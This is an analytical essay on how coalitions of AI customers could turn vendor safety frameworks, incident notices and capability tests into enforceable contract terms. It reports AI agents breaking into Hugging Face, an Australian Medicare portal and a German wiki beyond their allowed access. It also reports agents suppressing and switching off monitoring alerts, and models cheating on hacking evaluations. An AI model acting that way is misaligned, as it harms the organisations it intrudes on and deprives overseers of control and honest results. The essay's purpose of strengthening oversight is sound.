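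Newer work has made the proofs smaller and easier to split up. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many machines can share the work. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework for a model with 671 billion parameters. The framework's proofs stay the same size however large the model is, but a small proof can still take a long time to produce.

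Buyers would need proofs for only a sample of answers. If a vendor used a cheaper model for 10% of its answers, a coalition that demanded proofs for 30 answers picked at random after delivery would have a 96% chance of catching the substitution. At 44 minutes a token, proving thirty 100-token answers would take one machine about three months. That is expensive but conceivable for a small model, and probably impractical for the largest ones.

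### What remains a promise

A typical data clause might require the vendor to process prompts in the European Union, delete them within 30 days and never train on them. Without an enclave, buyers can verify very little of this.

- **Location:** The speed of light gives a crude check. A server that replies within five milliseconds can't be much more than 500 kilometres away, but it could forward the prompt to another continent. Attestation doesn't settle the matter either, since the signed statement identifies software, not a street address.
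- **Deletion:** The vendor can show an empty folder, but not that nobody copied the files first.
- **Training:** A buyer can plant an invented sentence in its prompts and later ask a new model to complete it. If the model does so, that is strong evidence of a breach. If it doesn't, the buyer has learned little, because models rarely repeat a sentence they saw once.

An enclave addresses concerns about both deletion and training if the attested code cannot store or pass on prompts. But it covers only the prompts that go through it. An employee may paste the same text into the vendor's ordinary chat website, or an assistant may send part of it to an outside search engine, so even a vendor that can prove what the enclave ran can't prove that no other machine holds a copy.

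For everything outside the enclave, buyers depend on weaker evidence, such as a SOC 2 report on the vendor's controls, and on penalties if a leak or a former employee reveals a breach. Those penalties have to be large because discovery is unlikely. If a vendor gains $100,000 by training on a customer's data and has a one-in-twenty chance of being caught, a penalty below $2 million will not deter it.

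### Whom these conditions protect

A coalition could put most of these conditions into a contract now. It can run the model-identity tests itself rather than depend on a checker the vendor pays, and it can require that confidential data go only to attested machines. An arbitrator can judge a missing signature or a set of dated samples without deciding what "safe" means.

But the conditions mainly protect the customer's secrets and ensure that the customer gets the model it paid for. They do little for people harmed by a model that a criminal is using or that escapes its developer's control. Strict privacy may even make crimes harder to stop, because a vendor that keeps no prompts can't review them to find out who was planning one. A coalition that also wants to protect the public could allow the vendor to store prompts briefly for that purpose, under access rules that an auditor can test.

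The identity check helps the public mostly by making other conditions harder to evade. If a coalition will buy only a version that has passed a safety test, sampling can help show that its members are getting that version, though the vendor could still sell an untested version to other customers.

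## Published safety frameworks as contract terms

Sampling a model's answers can show that a vendor is serving the version it tested, but not what the vendor did before release or would have done if a test had gone badly. For this, buyers usually look to the developer's safety framework, a published policy on which risks the developer tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026), and most other frontier developers (companies that train models among the most capable available) have followed.

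A coalition could include the clause "the vendor must have a safety framework and follow it" in its contracts. This clause contains several requirements, and different people can check each of them.

| Requirement | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| The document exists | Anyone with a web browser |
| It has certain contents | Anyone who reads it, though readers may disagree about vague passages |
| The vendor did what it promised | People who can see its records and talk to its staff |
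| The promised measures are adequate | Experts with the same access, who may still disagree |

Suppose a framework commits the vendor to test whether each new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Any buyer can confirm that the framework contains this commitment, but only someone who sees the dated logs can tell whether the vendor tested the final model or an earlier version. Biosecurity specialists would have to judge whether the tests were hard enough. If the contract doesn't separate publishing the commitment, testing the final model, and testing it rigorously, a vendor accused of a breach will offer evidence for the easiest requirement by linking to the framework.

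### Scoring the contents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governance, which covers who decides and who oversees the decision. Overall scores ranged from 8%, for Cohere, to 34%, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest on governance (49%) and reducing risks (41%), and OpenAI scored highest on identifying risks (32%) and analysing them (28%).

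The most useful figure for buyers is probably 54%, the score a hypothetical developer would get by adopting the best existing practice on every criterion. If a coalition asked for all of these practices, a vendor would find it hard to call any single one impossible, because some developer has already written each of them into its framework.

But these scores measure only the text of the frameworks, so a developer at the median could quickly reach 54% by copying paragraphs from its rivals. The paper's claim that closing the gap could make a substantial difference to safety rests on the assumption that better frameworks go with lower risk, which scoring the documents can't test.

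Scorers also disagree. Meta got 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this study, while AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Some ratings cover things outside the framework, such as published safety research. A coalition that required a score of at least 10% would accept Meta under this study's rating and reject it under AI Lab Watch's. It would do better to write the criteria it cares about into the contract as yes-or-no questions, such as whether the framework names the person who can stop a release.

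### What Anthropic promised about pausing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest history of the published frameworks and has caused the most argument. The original version defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards for models of a certain capability, with higher levels for more dangerous models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

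In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. The version of its safety policy then in force was eight days old. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that this version did not define ASL-4, although Anthropic had promised in the 2023 version to do so.

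A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that the current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests of whether a model was approaching the next level, and that these were missing. The main page listing past versions did not flag the change, though a marked-up PDF linked from it did.

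Anthropic seems to have followed the safety policy it had in May 2025 but not the one from September 2023. If a customer's contract had required Anthropic to "follow its safety framework", an arbitrator would first have had to decide which version applied.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. The policy no longer includes a general promise to pause, but version 3.4 (2026) keeps a narrower one. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise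 lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" pausing.

Anthropic gave several reasons in its announcement. The thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to build, since a RAND report had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model's weights from the most capable states. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

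Its main argument was that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Critics found this hard to accept from a company that had presented its earlier policy as a restraint on itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He called the new document a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, and said that everything depends on trust because Anthropic can change the contents at any time. He also cited Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic does not meet its own recommendations for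 the industry, at least while it is ahead, its experiment in self-governance has largely failed.

The critics are right that people relied on the old promise, but it would have made a poor contract term. Anthropic decided for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold, and if its own specialists couldn't tell, an arbitrator would have had little chance. The argument about competitors also gives customers reason to distrust any voluntary promise that puts a vendor at a disadvantage when rivals don't make it. A coalition can partly answer this by putting the same condition to every vendor, so that none loses the coalition's business to a less careful rival.

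A company may also do more than its policy requires. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was proactive and not a response to a particular security or safety risk, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This is to the company's credit, but customers could not have demanded the pause and can't object when it ends.

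### What outsiders can check in the current policy

Some of the commitments in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy are easy to check. Anthropic will publish a risk report, its assessment of how dangerous its models are, every three to six months, so a buyer can tell whether one is late. It will also record each revision of the policy in a change log and disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version of a risk report.

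It is harder to see whether Anthropic follows its internal procedures. About once a year, the company commissions a third party to review whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", and the clause describing it does not require Anthropic to publish it. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly summary.

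Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead rests heavily on the risks that competitors already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company accountable, must also approve it. The Trust can also request an outside review of a report, which may be private. Otherwise, Anthropic must have outsiders review its reasoning only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions.

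The company also decides what counts as highly capable. One test is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, if better hardware and algorithms together increase effective computing power ninefold in a normal year, a doubled pace would bring an 81-fold increase. No customer can measure this pace. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also lists changes to this threshold and to the one for novel biological and chemical weapons.

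Anthropic's share filing of 2 November warned that the company might be approaching the threshold, and the 10 November version indicated that the threshold should be treated as met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relied on Gizmodo's reporting. This disclosure deserves more weight than a blog post because American securities law punishes companies that mislead investors in such filings. Buyers could ask for the same kind of statement, signed by a company officer, with a penalty if it is false.

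The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic describes as public targets, not hard commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal, due by 1 January 2027, of finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run from April to September, and removed it from the list on 19 October. Keeping the old wording in a public archive is good practice. But Anthropic wrote the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, so a buyer can confirm only that the company declared success.

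### A document the vendor can rewrite

A vendor's published safety framework is usually not part of the contract unless a clause mentions it, because commercial agreements typically state that they contain everything the parties agreed. A clause requiring the vendor to "comply with its published safety framework, as amended from time to time" brings the framework into the contract, but it also lets the vendor drop any commitment by amending the framework.

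Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety policy since 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A customer who signed for two years on 1 October 2024 would have seen at least eight revisions before the contract ended. The board must approve each revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the company can't change the policy casually. But Anthropic promises only to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so customers may get no advance notice.

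Vendors have good reasons to revise these documents. Nobody in 2023 knew which tests would still be informative in 2026, and a contract that froze the old ones would waste the vendor's time. A coalition can allow revision and still protect itself with four terms:

- **A fixed version.** The contract attaches a dated copy of the framework and lists, say, twelve sentences that matter to the members. The vendor owes them those sentences, whatever it later puts on its website.
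- **Notice of change.** The vendor sends a marked-up copy 60 days before a new version takes effect. The customers then don't have to find the change in a linked PDF.
- **A right to audit.** Once a year an auditor appointed by the coalition may inspect the records for the listed commitments. One joint audit should also bother the vendor less than forty separate ones. If the vendor already commissions its own review, the members can start by asking for a copy.
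- **A right to leave.** If the vendor deletes or alters a listed sentence, any member may end its contract without charge and recover fees it has paid in advance.

The right to leave is the easiest of these to use, because an arbitrator only has to decide whether a sentence has changed, not whether the new version is less safe. Attaching a fixed version is powerful only if it contains real obligations. "We will publish a report every six months" is a real obligation, but a vendor that "aims to" do something can hardly breach its promise by failing to do it.

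Vendors' standard terms offer little of this. Online terms for business software, including AI services, commonly let the vendor change the service and cap its liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Small customers can rarely negotiate them. Model clauses, ready-made contract terms that buyers can copy, are a better starting point. The European Union's model contractual clauses for AI procurement by public bodies, revised in 2025, cover risk management, record-keeping and audits of the system. But they leave liability to the main contract, so a city that copied them would still have to negotiate how much the vendor would owe for a breach. They also cover particular systems, such as software that sorts benefit applications, rather than how a developer decides whether to release the underlying model.

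### What a breach has to cost

A promise binds a vendor that acts on its financial interest only if breaking it costs more than keeping it. The condition is the same as for a vendor tempted to train on its customers' data:

(chance that buyers prove the breach) × (vendor's loss if they do) > (what the breach saves)

Suppose a framework requires six weeks of testing before a release, and a vendor would gain $50 million by skipping the tests and reaching the market before a rival. Forty customers each pay $500,000 a year under contracts that cap liability at one year's fees, so together they can recover at most $20 million. They have a 50% chance of hearing about the skipped tests, then a 40% chance of getting the records, and then a 50% chance of persuading the arbitrator. Their chance of proving the breach is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%, so the vendor's expected loss from skipping the tests is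 $2 million, compared with a gain of $50 million.

Better evidence alone would not help here, because even with certain proof the vendor would lose only $20 million. The members have to put more at stake. If each member instead brought the vendor $5 million a year in profit, and all of them left for two years, the vendor would lose $400 million.

| Chance of proof | Loss if proved | Expected loss | Deters a $50 million breach? |
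|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 million | $2 million | No |
| 100% | $20 million | $20 million | No |
| 10% | $400 million | $40 million | No |
| 25% | $400 million | $100 million | Yes |

The numbers are invented, but a $20 million claim would matter little to a company the size of Anthropic, which the stock market valued at about $1.3 trillion in late November 2026. A coalition of small firms probably can't deter a leading developer from this kind of breach, though it might deter a start-up that depends on the coalition's business.

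A contract can make a breach easier to prove by replacing a fact that is hard to prove with one that is easy. If a vendor promises to test for six weeks, the parties can argue about what counts as testing. The contract can instead require the vendor to deliver signed test logs to the auditor ten days before release. If no logs arrive, the members can leave without proving what happened. A vendor could forge the logs, but that would be fraud, and individual employees would know about it. The contract should also name an arbitrator in advance, as the Bangladesh Accord did.

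Raising the penalty also lowers the chance of proof, because a vendor that would lose $400 million by admitting a lapse has a strong reason to hide it. The members may learn more if they charge much less for lapses that the vendor reports itself. The formula describes a vendor that weighs up a breach and decides to commit it, so it applies much less to one that skips a test because a tired engineer forgot.

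### Work that nobody measures

Even a condition with a sufficient penalty can do harm if it covers only part of what the vendor should be doing. In a simple version of Holmström and Milgrom's model of a teacher paid for test scores, she cares how many hours she works but not which task fills them, and she will work a certain number without a bonus. On a flat salary, she divides her time between test preparation and creativity as the school asks. If the school adds a bonus for test scores, however small, she spends all her hours on test preparation because only that work earns extra pay. If creativity is essential, the school does best to pay no bonus, even though it can measure test scores perfectly well.

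Suppose an AI vendor has ten safety engineers. Three run the tests listed in its framework, and seven look into odd behaviour that no customer has asked about. If customers start choosing vendors by how well their frameworks score, moving four of the seven to writing better documents will raise the vendor's score and bring in revenue, but the model may become less safe.

The risk that measured work will displace unmeasured work is a serious objection to rewarding vendors for every extra point, but a weaker one to setting a minimum standard. A clause that requires at least two engineers' worth of testing doesn't affect a vendor that already has three, and doesn't reward it for adding a fourth. A vendor that does no testing has to start, and the clause displaces little because that vendor wasn't doing the unmeasured work either. The two kinds of work may also help each other, because engineers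 investigating odd behaviour can use the logs the clause requires. Coalitions should set minimums for the things they can measure and avoid ranking vendors by them. Each minimum has to be low enough that a careful vendor already meets it, which limits how much it can achieve.

### Laws that buyers can cite

Governments have begun to require frameworks, which saves buyers some of the negotiation.

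| Rule | Since when | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework; a state office oversees developers |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks; companies that signed the Code's safety chapter send their framework to the EU's AI Office |

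California's law is the most useful to a private buyer because it makes the most information public. It applies in full to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. It prohibits them from making false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It also requires them to report serious incidents, which gives outsiders another source of information. But it doesn't require an outside audit, only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In the example above, a 10% chance of that fine would add $100,000 to the vendor's expected loss.

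The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office can also demand documents and run its own evaluations, but buyers mostly don't see the results. A coalition's contracts could treat a regulator's finding against the vendor as proof of a breach, so that members benefit from investigations they couldn't carry out themselves.

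Buyers also need to check which document a law covers. Anthropic meets these legal requirements through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports the critic Nathan Calvin's charge that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on models that the company uses only internally. A contract that requires the vendor to comply with "the safety framework it publishes under California law" could therefore omit commitments that coalition members had read in the better-known policy.

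The state laws may not last either. Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with Congress that, by Calvin's account, would replace significant parts of state law with federal rules. If such a bill passed, a clause that only requires the vendor to comply with SB 53 could become worthless. The coalition can copy the duties it wants into the contract in full, including publishing material changes within 30 days, so that the vendor still owes them to its customers if the state can no longer enforce them.

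## Incident notices after the 2026 agent breaches

Most promises in a safety framework concern work that customers never see, so a promise to report incidents looks easier to enforce. Suppose a contract includes the clause "The vendor shall tell customers of a serious safety incident within 72 hours". An arbitrator seems to need only the dates when the vendor learned of the incident and when it told its customers.

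Several AI companies would have had to act on such a clause in 2026, when agents they were testing or training got into other organisations' computers.

### Four dates for each breach

| Incident (all 2026) | Event | Developer discovers it | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure | Who brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 or 21 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | The victim |
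| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | The developer's own search |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations | From April | By 30 July | No date given | 30 July | The developer's own search |
| Gemini model enters three companies | May | By September | No date given | September | A journalist |
| OpenAI agents write to a German wiki | No date given | Reportedly weeks before 4 September | No date given | 4 September | Outside researchers |

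The two OpenAI breaches at the top are the best documented. Anthropic found its three cases itself, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest to April. Google confirmed the Gemini case about four months after the test, following a press report.

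Hugging Face, a platform for storing and sharing AI models and code, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to the agents, and they linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026).

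On those dates OpenAI would easily have met a 72-hour deadline. But 20 July is only one possible discovery date. In late May an internal team had seen agents break the rules by reaching the internet, and on 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident after agents caused an outage. OpenAI says that the people handling the July incident didn't know how much the earlier signs mattered. California's attorney general says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, which doesn't fit well with an internal alert on 19 July. Outside reviewers could not settle the question, because OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, two research groups, to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)). If the deadline is counted from late May, OpenAI was about seven weeks late.

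The Medicare dates are firmer because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. The Medicare portal holds statistics about Australia's public health insurance, and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had read patients' records. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security staff had documented the access by 12 August. They reported it to Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Someone there read the email almost 36 hours later.

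OpenAI attributed the four-week gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and has since apologised. The agency was not in a hurry to publish either. It first rated the impact as low, and its head of security wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement that neither side would announce anything without the other's consent. A victim may reasonably want a few days to fix the vulnerability before the breach becomes public, so a contract needs separate deadlines for telling the victim and telling everyone else.

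Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers, which had been edited about 20 times in the previous decade (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)). Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI seems to have treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and the wiki posts as a research finding. A notice clause that doesn't define "serious safety incident" lets the vendor decide each time whether an event counts as one.

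### The California suit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. It also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed or outside researchers have found.

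No court has tested any of this. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, and had notified the organisations affected (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*).

Some of the eighty losses of control may have had no victims, because an agent can break the rules of a test without touching anyone else's computers. The state says that in reply to its subpoenas it received, besides public material, only redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" about selected incidents. OpenAI may have notified everyone it needed to, or some affected organisations may never have heard. The attorney general says he can't get the full list even with subpoenas, so a coalition needs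 a contractual right to such a list and should not expect to get one later on request.

### An incident that nobody finds

Dates are easy to prove afterwards because emails have timestamps and security staff log their alerts. In the Medicare case, the records show that OpenAI knew at least 29 days before it wrote to Services Australia. If the contract requires the vendor to hand over such records in a dispute, an arbitrator can rule on whether the notice was late.

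But if nobody discovers an incident, the notice period never starts and the vendor can't miss the deadline. OpenAI found the Medicare access because, after the Hugging Face hack, it reviewed what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Services Australia had apparently noticed nothing in almost three months. Discovery also depends on monitoring, which may fail. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

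Searching for past incidents is also expensive. OpenAI has put the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at over $500,000 a day, according to *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), on the blog Bot Mutiny. A vendor that considers only money may prefer not to look. Suppose a vendor's old logs contain ten unnoticed incidents, a full review costs $2 million, and each incident that becomes public costs $1 million in lost business. Reviewing the logs and reporting everything would cost the vendor $12 million. If it didn't look and outsiders found two of the incidents, it would lose $2 million.

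A stricter clause gives the vendor even more reason not to look for incidents. If members can leave after any incident, and each one then costs the vendor $3 million, looking for incidents costs the vendor $32 million, compared with $6 million for not looking.

The coalition can make looking for incidents less expensive than not looking by charging less for those the vendor reports itself, as it could for breaches of a safety framework. Suppose the vendor pays $100,000 for each incident it reports and $3 million for each one an outsider reveals. Looking then costs $3 million, while not looking still costs $6 million. These figures are invented, and the coalition can't control how the press or other customers react, so the real advantage of looking would be smaller. Some vendors will look without this incentive, as OpenAI did, though after a public embarrassment.

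### What data-breach and aviation rules add

Data protection law already has a deadline of this kind. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that becomes aware of a leak of personal data has 72 hours to tell its regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It may send the details in stages, so an unfinished investigation is a poor excuse for not reporting. The UK regulator received about 14,000 reports in the GDPR's first year, up from about 3,300 in the year from April 2017. Most organisations did not have to report leaks before the GDPR, so the rise is good evidence that compulsion and fines lead organisations to report incidents they already know about, but much weaker evidence that they searched harder for them. Fewer than a fifth of the cases that the regulator closed required the organisation to do anything, which suggests that many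 firms reported minor incidents to be safe.

Aviation authorities have tried protecting people who report incidents. In the United States, a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, removes the names before using the reports. Denmark went further with a 2001 law that kept air traffic controllers' reports confidential, protected those who filed them and punished those who didn't. Reports rose from about 15 a year to about 980 in the first year. It is unclear how much of the increase came from the protection and how much from the requirement to report, but controllers had evidently been seeing far more incidents than they reported.

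AI developers have staff in the same position. Someone at OpenAI saw agents reach the internet in late May, but the news did not get to the people who needed it. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, though the company's new reporting framework lets any employee flag a case for investigation. A coalition could ask for more, such as a promise not to punish anyone who reports a problem and someone neutral outside the company to receive reports.

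The comparison with aviation does not hold when nobody saw the incident. A controller can see two planes come too close, but nobody was watching the agent that entered the Medicare portal. Many airlines partly address this problem by analysing recorded data from ordinary flights, where they find problems that no pilot has reported. An AI vendor can search its agents' logs in the same way.

The coalition then has to check how well the vendor's search finds incidents. Re-checking a random sample, as the engineers did in Gujarat, would be nearly useless. If a billion runs contain 80 incidents, an auditor who reads a million runs should expect to find 0.08 incidents. A better test is to stage incidents in a harmless setting and count how many the vendor's monitoring detects. If the auditor stages 20 and the vendor reports 15, the monitoring catches about three-quarters, and a vendor that has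 found 80 real incidents has probably missed around 27 more. This estimate assumes that the staged incidents are as hard to detect as the real ones, but an agent that conceals its actions could easily make the real ones harder.

### A clause, and how it would have worked in 2026

Vendors' own disclosure schedules are weakest for the cases that matter most to outsiders. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing model misalignment, under which it aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12 (Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*). It set no fixed timetable for complex cases, including those that involve third parties, and said the Hugging Face incident would have been one of these. The six reports it released that day did not include the Medicare incident, which it had known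 about for over a month. One of the six concerned a model that had uploaded a file to the internet without permission in October 2025, eleven months earlier (The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*).

OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as The Next Web points out. The code gives a provider five days from becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach. But those reports go to regulators, so customers need their own clause. It might read:

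> If an AI system under the vendor's control accesses or changes a system outside the vendor without the owner's permission or against the vendor's own restrictions, the vendor shall notify the coalition and the owner of any affected system within 72 hours. The 72 hours start as soon as the vendor's staff record the incident or anyone outside the vendor reports it to the vendor. This applies in testing, training and use. The first notice may be incomplete, and the vendor shall repeat it until the recipient acknowledges it. The vendor shall keep its agents' logs for two years and let the coalition's auditor test its monitoring with staged incidents.

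| Incident | Clock starts | Notice due | Notice sent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet | Late May | Within three days | None known | Breach |
| Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 20 or 21 July | Met |
| Medicare portal | 12 August at the latest | 15 August | 10 September | At least 26 days late |
| German wiki | Probably August | Probably August | No date given | Late, if Reuters is right |
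| Anthropic's three cases | First staff record | Three days later | No date given | Depends on the logs |
| Gemini's three companies | First staff record or the journalist's first call | Three days later | No date given | Depends on the logs |

The wording about the vendor's own restrictions is needed to cover the wiki, whose owner might be said to have given permission by letting anyone edit. It also covers the late-May sightings, if the team wrote them down. A notice then would have reached customers before the Medicare access and more than five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Customers could at least have asked OpenAI what it was doing about the problem.

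That wording would also produce so many notices that members would soon stop reading them, since an agent that opens a public web page during an offline test has broken a restriction. The coalition could let the vendor use a monthly list for cases in which an agent changed nothing and read nothing private. June's list would still have arrived before the attack on Hugging Face.

Whether Anthropic and Google would have met the deadline depends on their internal records. Google would have been at least three months late if its staff had logged the breaches in May, but might have been on time if it first heard of them from a journalist. The public can't tell which happened, but an arbitrator could under the clause because it requires the vendor to keep the logs. The contract must also say that a missing log counts against the vendor.

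Agents may break into organisations that are not the vendor's customers. Services Australia could not enforce a contract between OpenAI and forty other buyers unless the contract gave outsiders that right, which English law, for example, allows. Otherwise a coalition member would have to bring the claim, and it may not want to spend money doing so for another organisation.

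## Tests of dangerous capabilities and alignment

Customers get an incident notice only after an agent has done something wrong. A test before release could warn them earlier, and a clause requiring one looks easy to write: "A named outside body shall test each new model before release, state what access it had and publish the results."

The clause doesn't specify what the body should test for. A bank might want to know whether a model can break into a company's network, whether the vendor's safeguards would stop a criminal who asked it to, or whether the model might break into a system on its own while doing an ordinary job. These questions are about capability, safeguards and alignment, respectively, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a model may be skilled at hacking but refuse every request from a criminal, or it may often overstep its task without having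 the skill to do much harm.

| Test | What the testers do | What a bad result shows | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Set hard tasks, usually with the vendor's filters off | The model can do the dangerous thing | Better tools or more attempts might have succeeded |
| Safeguards | Play the criminal, with the filters on | There is a way through | A more patient attacker may find another |
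| Alignment | Give the model a chance to misbehave and watch | It misbehaves in at least that situation | It may act differently elsewhere, or when it doesn't suspect a test |

In each case bad news is more reliable than good news, which is awkward for a buyer who wants reassurance.

### What a model can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures hacking skill with 95 short tasks at four difficulty levels, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert tasks on average, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. The gap is within the margin of error, according to The Decoder, so it doesn't show which model is better at hacking.

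AISI also tests whether models can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts. One success would have been enough to show that the model can do this, at least in simulation. But if its true success rate is 20% and AISI had tried only three times, all three attempts would have failed about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), and readers might have concluded that GPT-5.5 couldn't do it.

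Testers can miss an ability in other ways, such as by wording a task badly or cutting the model off too soon. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns that evaluators may seriously misjudge a model's abilities if they do too little to draw them out. AISI found that raising an agent's computing limit changes which tasks it can solve. It also switches off the developer's filters for these tests, as it describes for an exercise with seven models and 122 runs, because otherwise it would partly be measuring the filters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, counts "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common flaws in safety arguments.

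A score can also be too high because the model saw the questions in training or cheated on the test. Evaluators can reduce the first risk by keeping the questions or answers private, according to the International Network's guidance. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked for cheating tried it in some of its hacking tests, and The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand to keep cheating out of the published scores, which takes time that testers often don't have.

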